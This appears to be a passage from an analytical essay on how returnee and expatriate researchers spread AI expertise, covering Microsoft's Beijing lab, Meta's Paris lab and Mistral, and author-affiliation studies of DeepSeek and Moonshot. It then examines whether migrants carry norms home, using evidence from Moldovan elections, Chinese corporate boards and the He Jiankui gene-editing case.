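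Other companies were coming to the same conclusion. An MIT Technology Review article on companies that go abroad for researchers noted that IBM also ran a laboratory in China. The Abacus cites figures from China's Ministry of Commerce showing that fewer than 20 multinationals had research centres in the country before 1997, and 750 had them by 2005. Microsoft would very likely have opened a laboratory in Beijing without Lee, perhaps a year or two later.

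Lee and the other early leaders had more influence on how good the laboratory became. In *Growing a generation of computer scientists*, Microsoft Research's account of the laboratory's first 20 years, Baining Guo recalls that Harry Shum, one of the founders, persuaded him to leave a successful career at Intel. Ya-Qin Zhang, another of the first hires, was running the laboratory by the time Microsoft published *Maturing Fast* (2002). All three men had earned doctorates in the United States. A company without such contacts would have had more trouble convincing established researchers that a new laboratory in Beijing was worth the risk.

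These men taught younger colleagues how to do research. By Guo's account, the laboratory took on few projects and aimed for the best work in the world. Colleagues looked for flaws in each other's ideas, and people expected their first attempts to fail. Knowing which problem deserves two years' work is tacit knowledge, and most of those who learned it in Beijing were recent graduates of Chinese universities. The laboratory had employed 2,500 student interns by its tenth anniversary. Microsoft counted about 7,000 alumni of the laboratory by its twentieth.

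The laboratory's ResNet design, from 2015, is good evidence that people could learn this at home, because none of the four researchers who created it had studied in the United States. Kaiming He left for Facebook in California in 2016. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a Chinese company known for face recognition, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, which makes software for self-driving cars.

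Other alumni founded or ran some of China's most prominent AI companies:

- **SenseTime.** Tang Xiao'ou, who founded this computer-vision company, had led a research group at the laboratory.
- **Megvii.** Yin Qi, one of its founders, had been an intern there.
- **Baidu.** Ya-Qin Zhang became president of the search company in 2014.
- **Alibaba Cloud.** Wang Jian, a former deputy head of the laboratory, built Alibaba's cloud computing business.
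- **01.AI and StepFun.** Kai-Fu Lee and Jiang Daxin, a former researcher at the laboratory, each founded a company in 2023 to develop large language models.

Guo mentions a claim, attributed only to what "some say", that more than half of China's technology leaders came from the laboratory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that criticises Microsoft for its work in China, agrees that the company trained a generation of Chinese AI experts, but argues that the knowledge and tools it transferred also strengthened China's military and surveillance state. Microsoft's veterans and its critics both have reasons to present the laboratory as decisive. The laboratory chose its staff from the best graduates in the country, many of whom would have done well at another foreign laboratory or an American university. The list of companies therefore overstates what the laboratory itself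 added, though ResNet suggests that it added a good deal.

Political tension has since made it harder for Microsoft to defend the laboratory. An undated issue of The Abacus cites a *New York Times* report that the company would keep it open. The laboratory then still had hundreds of researchers and was Microsoft's largest outside the United States.

### From Facebook's Paris laboratory to Mistral

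Facebook hired Yann LeCun in 2013 to lead its AI research. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had studied in Paris and was a professor at New York University. The company opened its Paris laboratory in June 2015 with six researchers, and LeCun supervised it from New York.

Recent accounts give LeCun much of the credit for Facebook's Paris laboratory. Fortune (2025) writes that he convinced the company to open it, and Sifted, which covers European start-ups, writes that he pushed for it. In 2015, the company's executives talked mainly about talent. Facebook first considered Britain, according to AFP's *Facebook opens new artificial intelligence lab in Paris* (2015), and its technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, said the company chose Paris for its concentration of experts in computing and AI. Facebook (2015) gave the same reason and announced an agreement with Inria, the French national institute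 for computer science. In an interview that FOSSASIA (2015) reposted, LeCun also spoke of using Europe's pool of talent.

LeCun also had allies, including Laurent Solly, the head of Facebook France. L'Observateur's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Solly described a hard fight inside the company to get Paris selected. It also lists tax incentives for research among France's attractions.

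These accounts are compatible if Facebook already wanted a laboratory in Europe and was deciding where to put it. In that case LeCun mainly influenced the choice of city, and without him the laboratory might well have gone to London. Facebook later did the same elsewhere, opening laboratories near universities whose professors did not want to move to California. "Basically you have to get the talent where it is," LeCun told reporters (Fortune, 2018). American visa refusals can also lead companies to move work to where the researchers are.

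The choice of city mattered most for students. *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a study by the French consultancy Asterès that Meta (formerly Facebook) helped to fund, used LinkedIn to trace 123 people who had worked at the laboratory. More than half had come as doctoral students, under a French scheme in which a company and a university jointly supervise a thesis. Of the 42 who had finished their doctorates, 26 had left Meta, compared with nine of the 59 people who had joined as researchers or engineers. About 93 percent of those who were no longer students still worked in France. A laboratory in London might have hired many of the same people, but they would have had to emigrate to get the same training.

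Nine of the alumni worked at Mistral, a Paris company that develops large language models, and six at the Paris office of Google DeepMind. Mistral's founders Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked at Facebook's laboratory, where they helped to create the first Llama model. Their co-founder Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind's Paris office, where he co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, an influential study of how much data a model of a given size needs. DeepMind had opened that office in 2018 under Rémi Munos, a French researcher from its London headquarters.

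The three founded Mistral in April 2023 and released their first model that September. In the company's own tests, it beat a Llama 2 model from Meta that was nearly twice as large. Meta had already published Llama's design and the mix of data used to train it, so outsiders could build on both. MosaicML, a Californian company, had matched the smallest Llama model in May without anyone who had built Llama. The founders' experience probably saved Mistral months of mistakes, and it must have reassured investors, but a capable team could have done much of the same work using public sources.

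Lample had taken a master's degree in Pittsburgh, but he and his colleagues did much of the work on Llama in Paris. The American company provided salaries and computing power, and the staff developed the tacit knowledge in Paris, so it would also be misleading to describe this as American know-how that travelled to France. Asterès accepts that it cannot prove that working at the laboratory made its alumni's companies successful. Besides Mistral, these include Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, where three of the six founders were alumni.

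LeCun, the best-known advocate of Meta's Paris laboratory, announced late in 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start AMI Labs, which works on "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world and not only generate text. He told a conference in Paris that this work had to happen there because Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotised by generative models", Sifted reported. His departure may draw more researchers out of Meta. In spring 2025, Asterès found that 50 of the 59 researchers and engineers who had joined the laboratory since 2015 were still with the company.

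## Who built DeepSeek and Moonshot

Mistral's founders learned much of their trade in the Paris offices of foreign companies. In 2023, the year Mistral was founded, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI began building large language models in China. DeepSeek relied mostly on people who had trained in China, while Moonshot's founder had earned a doctorate in the United States. Both companies release open-weight models that rank among the best available, so comparing them helps show how much returnees have contributed to China's progress.

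### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) reconstructed the careers of DeepSeek's researchers. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for the 223 people credited on the company's first five technical papers and found profiles for 211. Each profile lists the author's institutional affiliations over the years, which can show moves between countries, such as from China to the United States and back. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford where Zegart works, published an update by the same two researchers that added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

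| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
| People who signed every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Of those, only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 | 10 |

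More than half of the authors with a known history had published only from Chinese addresses. In the 2025 study, 53 people had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes, 21 to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua. In the update, 70.3 percent of authors who had moved between countries ended up in China.

Of the 49 people with an American affiliation in the 2025 study, 31 had it for only one year and nine had it for five years or more. Three of those nine still had an American affiliation. The update found 13 people with five years or more, most of whom had gone back. It found no sign that a longer stay made people more likely to remain, but with so few people, only a very strong effect would have shown up.

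The update had no affiliation for 85 of the 356 authors. The share who never left China would be 41 percent if none of the 85 had spent their whole careers there, and 65 percent if all of them had. The true share is probably closer to 65 percent, because in the 2025 study the authors without affiliations had published very little and were probably junior staff.

DeepSeek credited 197 people on its V3 paper, but not all of them are researchers. Thirty annotated data, and 17 worked in business and compliance. Few such people are likely to have studied abroad, and their careers are little guide to who designed the model.

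Zegart and Johnston also used citations to challenge the popular idea that DeepSeek succeeded with untested young people. The 31 people named on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for contributors to OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's most regular contributors with OpenAI's full list, and DeepSeek's full list had a median of 249. The later rise to 681 came partly from the attention DeepSeek's papers received in 2025, so it does not mean the company had hired more experienced people.

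### People who share a name

Zegart and Johnston's list of American affiliations for DeepSeek's authors probably contains errors. It includes Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital, Zero to Three (a charity for babies and toddlers), ORCID (which issues identity numbers to researchers) and Creative Commons (which writes copyright licences). A few of these links may be real, but in most cases OpenAlex has probably merged people with the same name.

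Such errors are common. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, notes that many author profiles list dozens of institutions, including many the author never had any connection with. Chinese names cause particular trouble. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives the example of Xiaohong Chen, whom OpenAlex credits with 19,030 publications. Names that differ in Chinese characters often look identical in Roman letters. The matching method in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) made no false matches among names in Chinese characters, but nearly one match in twenty was false when the names were in Roman letters.

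A merged profile combines the affiliations and citations of different people. If OpenAlex confused a DeepSeek engineer who never left Beijing with a well-known chemist in Ohio, the engineer would gain an American affiliation and several thousand citations. The Hoover Institution update describes the 80 authors with American affiliations as the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations, but merged profiles alone could account for some of that distinction. A single misfiled paper would also look exactly like a one-year stay in the United States, the most common kind of stay in the data.

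The 2025 study found 31 people who had signed all of DeepSeek's first five papers, and a year later the count for all seven papers was also 31. Anyone who signed all seven also signed the first five, so these must be the same people. The 2025 study listed 14 of them with only Chinese affiliations, but a year later only ten were listed that way. At least four people may have published from a foreign address in the meantime, but it seems more likely that OpenAlex changed its records.

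Some individual career paths in the 2025 study are also hard to believe. It lists Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang as having moved to the United States and stayed there, although both are credited on every DeepSeek paper. It lists the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, but his publicly known career, at Zhejiang University and then at a hedge fund, was in China.

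OpenAlex can also miss time spent abroad, because it records only published work. Someone who took a master's degree in California without writing a paper there would appear never to have left China. The 2025 study's data therefore don't fully support its statement that more than half of the researchers never went abroad to study or work. But merged names mostly add foreign addresses, and more than half of the researchers still have none, so the finding that DeepSeek drew mainly on people who trained in China is probably sound.

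It is harder to judge what the others learned abroad. The four core contributors to DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model for programming, were also core contributors to R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. The data list foreign affiliations for all four, but two of these are doubtful, which weakens the evidence for the importance of returnees. Dejian Yang appears in the data as having worked for Pharmaron, a contract drug research company. The data place Daya Guo's Microsoft Research affiliation in Britain, but it could easily refer to the company's much larger laboratory in Beijing. Qihao Zhu's link to Carnegie Mellon University and Zhihong Shao's to the University of Michigan are more plausible.

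### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is easier to trace. Sheehan and Zhuang report that he finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and went to Carnegie Mellon for a doctorate in computer science, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers with some of the most influential researchers in the field. He returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023.

By late 2025 Moonshot had raised more than a billion dollars, and American start-ups were building products on its Kimi models because they were good and cheap. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model and about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

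Yang went home with research training, a reputation and contacts among leading American researchers. His papers would have reached China without him, since anyone could read them. His reputation probably mattered more in 2023, when investors had little else to judge a new company by.

Kimi K2 began with the published architecture of DeepSeek-V3, so Moonshot, a returnee's company, built on the work of a team that had mostly stayed in China. A study of Moonshot's authors like the one done on DeepSeek's would show whether its staff had travelled as much as its founder.

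Other senior researchers have moved more recently. Yonglong Tian, formerly of OpenAI, now leads the Chinese internet company Tencent's work on models that handle images and other media as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists, across all fields, who left American posts for top jobs in China in the first eight months of 2026.

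Money does not fully explain these moves. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as big Chinese technology companies. She pointed to the barriers to promotion that Asians face in American workplaces and to the frontier work now available in China. Official suspicion of Chinese-born scientists in the United States is another reason. Lee added that returnees face more bureaucracy and political constraint, and that some lose their foreign collaborators.

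Once they are in China, their know-how can spread through ordinary job changes. According to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, ByteDance's large-model unit, within a year. About 30 of them joined Tencent, including Feng Jiashi, who had led research on visual models. The best-paid specialists in China now earn up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year. About a dozen Chinese companies can still pay for heavy training of their own models, so a method developed at one can reach the others within a few hires, whether or not its inventor has ever lived abroad.

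### Why most stayed and most returned

Sheehan and Zhuang appear to contradict the DeepSeek studies. They followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. In the article that KrASIA republished, Sheehan called America's success in keeping them "honestly quite surprising".

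The two results are compatible because they are based on different groups. If 100 of 1,000 Chinese researchers in the United States went home, 90 percent would have stayed. If a start-up in Hangzhou then hired ten of those 100, along with 30 people who never left China, all of its American-trained staff would be returnees. A count of the start-up's staff would leave out the researchers who stayed in the United States.

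DeepSeek's figure is only 70.3 percent because some authors moved on or never lived in China, and probably also because some profiles were merged. A list of people who worked for a Chinese company cannot establish that the United States has trouble keeping the researchers it trains, although the Hoover Institution update presents the figure as evidence of this. The Carnegie figures are better evidence, and they suggest that the United States keeps most of those researchers.

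The Carnegie sample had only 100 people, so its ten returnees are consistent with a true return rate of anywhere from about 6 to 17 percent. The follow-up also lasted only six years. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which uses the career histories of 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations, suggests that people who return tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorates. Some of the 87 were still students in 2019 and may yet return.

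Rapid growth in the field also makes emigration look more permanent than it may prove to be. The Atlas groups researchers by the year they finished their doctorates, and the groups grow from 164 people in 2015 to 1,480 in 2025. Today's data therefore include many people who went abroad recently and have not yet decided whether to stay.

The number of returnees can also rise sharply while most emigrants stay abroad, simply because there are more emigrants. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) reports that the number of scientists moving back to China each year rose 45-fold, from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, counting those who published in highly selective journals. Over a similar period, the share of Chinese recipients of American science and engineering doctorates who were still in the United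 States five years later fell from more than 90 percent to about 83 percent. Their chance of leaving roughly doubled, so most of the remaining increase must come from growth in the number of Chinese scientists abroad.

| People counted | Where they were | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 | 87% in the US and 10% in China in 2025 | Sheehan and Zhuang |
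| Recent Chinese recipients of US science and engineering doctorates | About 83% still in the US | Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions |
| DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries | 70% in China in 2026 | Hoover Institution |
| AI researchers in the Atlas with Chinese doctorates | 79% in China | Tech Buzz China |

None of these rows includes people who decided not to go to America. Their share has grown since 2019, when MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported that most Chinese AI researchers lived abroad. According to figures in City AM, around three-fifths of the 2025 NeurIPS researchers with a first degree from China had stayed there for further study. Fortune (2026), citing the AI Index, reports that the flow of AI researchers into the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, though more still arrive than leave.

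The fall in arrivals may matter more than the departures. Lee told Times Higher Education that if fewer Chinese students take American doctorates, the United States loses a long-standing source of researchers for its laboratories. The effect on the spread of know-how is less obvious, because fewer Chinese researchers will be in American laboratories either to pick up tacit knowledge or to contribute their own.

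### What a returnee adds to a laboratory

The DeepSeek and Carnegie figures show where people are but not what they contribute. Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou tried to measure that in a working paper, which the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarises. They used more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 in selective journals of chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. They inferred ethnicity from names and defined returnees as ethnically Chinese scientists whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one.

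Each scientist's score was based on citations, adjusted for the number of co-authors and compared with those of people who published in the same year. When a scientist in China wrote a paper with a returnee for the first time, the local scientist's score rose by about 8 percent that year, and three years later it was about 15 percent higher.

Ru and colleagues studied only scientists who already had co-authors outside China. Without this restriction, a before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because a scientist who finds a returnee to work with may be starting to work with foreigners generally. Among scientists who already had foreign contacts, a gain after working with a returnee is more likely to come from something specific to the returnee, perhaps specialised expertise or knowledge of how the leading journals work. The result held up under several statistical methods.

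This deals with only one kind of selection. Returnees can choose whom to work with, and may be good at spotting people who are about to become more successful. A local scientist might also win a large grant, spend part of it on working with a returnee, and write better papers because of the grant. Only a natural experiment would rule this out. The gain grew over three years, which suggests that people were learning, since a single successful joint paper would be more likely to give a brief boost. But repeated collaboration with the same returnee could produce the same pattern.

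Ru and colleagues also found gains among scientists who had never worked with either a returnee or a foreign co-author. At a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with scores about 17 percent higher among these scientists, after adjusting for the institution's existing strength. Oddly, having a returnee at the institution appears to help more than writing papers with one. This may be because scientists with no outside contacts start from low scores, so a small improvement is a large percentage. But universities that are improving quickly also attract returnees more easily, and adjusting for past strength does not fully remove that effect. The 17 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence than the 8 and 15 percent figures.

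The benefits were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences. Returning chemists later did better than similar scientists who had stayed in the United States, while returning life scientists fell behind their counterparts there. Ru and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that some research environments were better able to use what returnees knew. Breschi and colleagues suspected a similar reason why Indian inventors made so little use of the diaspora's patents.

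The study does not cover AI. Chinese laboratories had plenty of capable engineers by the 2020s, which might make a returnee's knowledge easier to use. But AI research is published quickly, so a returnee has less to add.

Better scientists also became more likely to return. Among Chinese scientists in the United States, the gap in return rates between the top and bottom halves widened by about 3 percentage points between 2003 and 2022, almost entirely because of chemistry. This complicates any study that compares returnees with those who stayed abroad. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) describes research in *Science* which found that young scientists recruited from abroad by a Chinese government programme published more than their counterparts who remained overseas. The programme may have given them better conditions, but it had also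 selected them from a pool of applicants.

Tian (2016), in *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress*, separated returnees by where they had earned their degrees. The growth in China's research output came mainly from returnees with Chinese degrees, who had trained at home, gone abroad to work or do research, and come back. The many short American stays among DeepSeek's authors, if they are real, would fit this pattern better than Yang's full doctorate does.

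### Whether China would have caught up anyway

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a Chinese company can reach the frontier without many returnees. Training a very large model should require tacit knowledge, as Meta's trouble with OPT suggests. According to the abstract of its V3 paper, which Zegart and Johnston reprint, DeepSeek trained a model with 671 billion parameters without ever having to return to an earlier saved copy because of a spike in the loss. That is the company's own account, and it had two more years of published experience to learn from than Meta did. Still, somebody at DeepSeek knew how to do this, and most of the staff had learned their skills in China.

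The company also invented its own methods. Its V2 model used a new way to compress the data that a model keeps in memory while it writes, which cut that memory by 93 percent compared with DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model. Returnees may have helped invent this technique, but they could not have brought it from abroad because it did not yet exist anywhere else.

Open models and papers, which can spread between countries without migrants, supplied much of the rest. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released six smaller models, which it had built on existing Qwen and Llama models and trained on R1's outputs.

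But a count of people who never left China leaves out what they learned from people who did. An engineer who studied at Peking University under a professor with an American doctorate appears in the data as wholly Chinese-trained. There are many such professors. Half of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang traced took posts at leading Chinese universities, and Xie and Freeman found that returnees help write a large share of Chinese papers. The early leaders of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory passed on their American training in the same way. Lee's example of the tacit knowledge that moves with a researcher is knowing how to choose the most useful research questions, which students can learn from a supervisor without leaving home.

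The Hoover Institution update is therefore right that China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States, but that doesn't show China would have done so as soon without returnees. They probably mattered most in the 2000s and 2010s, when fewer people in China could teach research at the highest level. By 2023 their former students could do much of the teaching and research. The Atlas from Tech Buzz China includes 596 researchers who earned doctorates in China in 2025, compared with a few dozen a year in the early groups. Moonshot might not exist without Yang, but another Chinese company would probably have produced a comparable model within a year or so, since DeepSeek did.

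Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a brief based on the first DeepSeek study, calls for the United States to reinvest in attracting and retaining the best researchers. That may be wise for American laboratories, but it would have done less to hold back DeepSeek, because at least 145 of DeepSeek's authors had no recorded link with any foreign institution.

Emigrants who stay abroad may also help China. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that the harm to the United States when scientists go home is less clear-cut than most observers assume. Tian found that scientists in China benefited greatly from working with overseas Chinese colleagues. A returnee can train a whole team but will gradually lose touch with American laboratories, while someone who stays in California keeps up to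 date.

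## Whether migrants carry norms home: elections, boardrooms and gene editing

Returnees helped bring technical skill to China's AI laboratories, and they may also have brought expectations about how developers should use that skill. Researchers have hardly studied whether returnees carry such expectations in AI. The evidence is better in politics, company boards and medicine, where researchers can examine election results, company accounts and a public scandal.

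The sociologist Peggy Levitt calls the ideas and habits that migrants pass home "social remittances", by analogy with the money they send. She studied Boca Canasta, a village in the Dominican Republic, and the part of Boston where many of its people had settled. According to the online journal Migration Information Source, she saw norms, practices, identities and social capital (useful contacts and trust) moving between the two places through visits, letters, videos and phone calls. Levitt and Lamba-Nieves explain in *It's Not Just about the Economy, Stupid* (2010) that the effects can be bad as well as good. An engineer could come back from Silicon Valley in the habit of testing models carefully, or of releasing them first and fixing them later.

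### Votes in Moldova

Hardly anyone emigrated from Moldova, a small former Soviet republic, until a Russian financial crisis wrecked its economy in 1998. By 2009, more than 300,000 of its 3.6 million people had left. About 40 percent of the emigrants went west, many to Italy, and 60 percent went east, mostly to Russia. Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues (2016) used this split in *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* to test whether emigrants change the politics of the people they leave behind.

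Some of the first villagers to leave could get a Romanian passport because of their ancestry, or knew people in Western Europe from trading across the Romanian border. Others belonged to ethnic minorities with contacts in Russia or Turkey. Later migrants largely followed their neighbours, so similar villages a few kilometres apart ended up with relatives in very different countries.

Barsbai and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment. They compared the Communist Party's share of the vote across 848 communities in the July 2009 election, when the party lost power. They adjusted for how each community had voted in 1994 and 1998, before the emigration began, and for its ethnic mix, education and distance from the Romanian border. They also used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate how badly each local economy had suffered in the 1990s.

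For every 1 percent of a community's people who had moved west, the Communist share of the vote was about 0.6 percentage points lower. A village with 5 percent of its people in the West would have voted about 3 points less Communist than a similar village with none. Migration to the East raised the Communist share, but by a smaller amount.

| Election | Change in Communist vote per 1% of people in the West | Change per 1% of people in the East |
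|---|---|---|
| 2001 | No clear change | No clear change |
| 2005 | No clear change | No clear change |
| April 2009 | −0.40 points | +0.27 points |
| July 2009 | −0.63 points | +0.39 points |
| November 2010 | −0.85 points | No clear change |

The people who went west were mostly young and educated, like opposition voters, so their departure alone would have raised the Communist share of the vote. If 45 of a village's 100 voters support the Communists and five opposition voters leave, the Communist share rises from 45 to 47 percent. The actual share fell, so the people who stayed must have changed their votes by more than the raw figures suggest. If every migrant to the West would have voted for the opposition, the effect on those who stayed was about 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.6.

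Barsbai and colleagues think the migrants persuaded people by phone. Nearly all of them phoned home, and the volume of calls from abroad more than tripled between 2005 and 2009, just when the villages began to vote differently. One migrant in Italy told the researchers she had called her family and neighbours before the July election to warn them against Communist campaigners' gifts of vodka and potatoes. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because if all the westward migrants would have voted for the opposition, the effect was already 1.1 points in 2005, before most of the growth in calls.

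The destination mattered even within the West. The effect was 1.3 points for migration to countries that the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, rates as full democracies. For "flawed" democracies such as Italy and Romania, it was 0.33 points, indistinguishable from zero. Migrants to the two groups of countries were similar in age, education and the amount of money they sent home. Those in Italy also kept in touch with home, with calls averaging about an hour a week for each Moldovan there.

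This also counts against the explanation that families backed pro-European parties only to make visas easier for their relatives, because families with someone in Italy had the same reason to do so. Opinion polls also suggest that people changed their minds. After 2006, people in communities with many migrants in the West lost trust in the government and local media, relative to communities whose migrants had gone east.

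An exit poll of 7,344 voters in November 2010 found that returnees from the West were 7 points less likely to vote Communist than people who had never lived abroad. People with a relative in the West were 8 points less likely to do so. These simple comparisons may partly reflect who migrated rather than the effect of migration. People with no family abroad were also less likely to vote Communist where many neighbours had gone west, so the influence seems to have spread beyond migrants' households.

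The evidence that migrants in Russia spread the opposite message is weaker. The American Economic Association's *Phoning in your vote* (2017), a summary of the published article, describes them as reinforcing Communist ideas, but that effect had vanished by late 2010. Emigrants' own votes still divide by host country. According to *Elections in Moldova*, Moldovans in Europe and America voted almost entirely for pro-European parties in the 2024 and 2025 elections, while those in Russia favoured pro-Russian ones. Some emigrants probably chose their destination partly because of their politics.

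Barsbai and colleagues estimate that the Communists would have been one seat short of keeping power in July 2009 if nobody had emigrated west. But Moldovans had few other sources of information about Western Europe. The state controlled the main television channels, and only 3 percent of people had internet access in 2008. The effect of emigration was largest in rural, older and less educated communities. AI researchers in Beijing can read whatever American companies publish about safety, so returnees have less new information to bring them. Barsbai and colleagues also mention Cuba and Iran, where decades of emigration to democracies have done little for democracy at home.

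### Returnees on Chinese company boards

A villager can vote differently with almost no effort, but changing how a company works takes somebody with power inside it. A returnee who joins a company's board is therefore a closer parallel to one who brings a safety practice into an AI laboratory. Giannetti, Liao and Yu (2014), in *The Brain Gain of Corporate Boards*, collected the biographies of 32,823 directors of 1,667 listed Chinese companies between 1999 and 2009. They counted study or work outside mainland China as foreign experience.

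A company that is already planning to expand abroad may look for such directors, so simply comparing companies with and without them would mislead. Giannetti and colleagues instead used the different dates on which provincial governments began offering tax breaks, subsidised housing and school places to distinguished emigrants who came home. When a province started had little to do with how rich it was. Guangdong began in 1999 and Beijing in 2000, but much poorer Inner Mongolia and Yunnan followed in 2001, well before Shanghai in 2005.

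The provinces designed the policies to attract scientists and entrepreneurs, not to change company boards. But most directors of Chinese companies live in the province where the company is headquartered. When a province attracted returnees, its companies had more of them to choose from as directors, while similar companies elsewhere did not. Giannetti and colleagues used the timing of the policies to predict each company's share of directors with foreign experience, then compared that predicted share with the company's results.

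Companies with more of these directors became more productive and, a year later, more profitable. Their stock-market value also rose relative to the value of the assets in their accounts. In the simple comparison, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the share of such directors went with a rise of only 0.05 standard deviations in this ratio. In the strictest test using the policies, the rise was 0.78 standard deviations, enough to move a company from the middle of the ranking to above the 80th percentile.

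The two estimates of the same effect differ sixteenfold, which is a reason for some caution. Giannetti and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the people the policies attracted. But the policies also brought returnees into universities, start-ups and the companies' own staff, which could have raised performance without any change on the board. A further check showed that the gains went to companies that hired such directors and not to all companies in the province, but those companies may have hired other returnees as well.

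The changes in how the companies behaved are more relevant to norms. The companies did less "earnings management", or adjusting accounts to make profits look better or steadier. They also exported more and bought more foreign companies, particularly in the countries where their directors had lived.

Governance also varied with the host country. Companies whose directors had lived in places with strong legal protection for investors, mainly the United States, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong, tended to have cleaner accounts and executive pay that followed performance more closely. Companies whose directors had lived in countries known for good management, such as Germany and Sweden, tended to operate more efficiently. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the provincial policies affected how many returnees a company could hire but not where those returnees had lived.

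The directors' ability is also hard to separate from what they had learned abroad. Giannetti and colleagues tried to measure ability by the entrance scores of the Chinese universities that directors had attended, and found no link with performance. But this is a poor test, because only 3,696 of the directors named their university and the study placed everyone else in the lowest category. Returnees may also have monitored managers more strictly simply because they owed fewer favours to local politicians, which would make them useful even if they brought no new norm home.

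Foreign directors did not bring Chinese companies the same benefits as Chinese directors with foreign experience. Giannetti and colleagues suggest that a shared background helps returnees overcome cultural barriers. A Chinese engineer who argues for safety tests may likewise get a better hearing in a Chinese company than an American consultant would.

Cleaner accounts and higher profits benefit shareholders, so the companies had reasons to accept what the returnees proposed. Safety testing costs money and mostly protects other people, which makes it more like corporate social responsibility. Later studies of Chinese listed companies have generally linked directors with foreign experience to higher social responsibility scores. But these scores rely heavily on companies' own reports, and a director who has worked abroad may improve the reporting more than the conduct.

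### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, to try to disable the CCR5 gene and make the children resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing it on by washing the sperm, so there was little medical reason for the experiment. Any children the girls have could inherit the change.

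He Jiankui earned his doctorate at Rice University in Houston and worked at Stanford before returning to China in 2012. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) describes his American training as mathematical modelling and reading DNA sequences, which does not support the idea that he learned gene editing in the United States and took it home. He and Michael Deem, his supervisor at Rice, had modelled how CRISPR evolves in bacteria, where it serves as an immune system, but the first paper to show that it could edit genes came out in June 2012, the year he left. By early 2017 several groups in China had edited embryos that could not develop into babies, and one of them had edited CCR5, so he could have learned the technique from papers or from colleagues at home.

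His American contacts contributed more. His company, Direct Genomics, licensed a sequencing method invented by Stephen Quake, his supervisor at Stanford, and American scientists joined its advisory board. He later returned to Stanford at least four times to consult researchers and ethicists, according to The Stanford Daily's *Former Stanford postdoc criticized for creating the world’s first gene-edited babies*. These connections made him look like a member of a field in which he had published very little. Shenzhen supplied much of the money, reportedly $6 million, under a programme to attract researchers from abroad.

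Many people knew of his plans. Ryan Ferrell, his publicist, listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing, in both China and the United States. Their reactions varied:

- **Deem** sat in on a meeting in June 2017 at which He asked couples for their consent. His lawyers said that he had not met the parents of the babies. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, cites reports by the news site STAT that Deem regularly received data from the trial, which he denies, and that Rice investigated him. He left the university in 2020.
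- **Quake** advised against the experiment, and then urged He to get proper ethical approval. When He told him of the pregnancy, Quake replied that it was "quite an achievement".
- **Craig Mello**, a Nobel laureate who advised Direct Genomics, warned that the experiment put the child's health at risk and asked not to hear any more about it.
- **Matthew Porteus**, a Stanford paediatrician, spent at least half an hour telling He why it was wrong, and assumed that he had dissuaded him.

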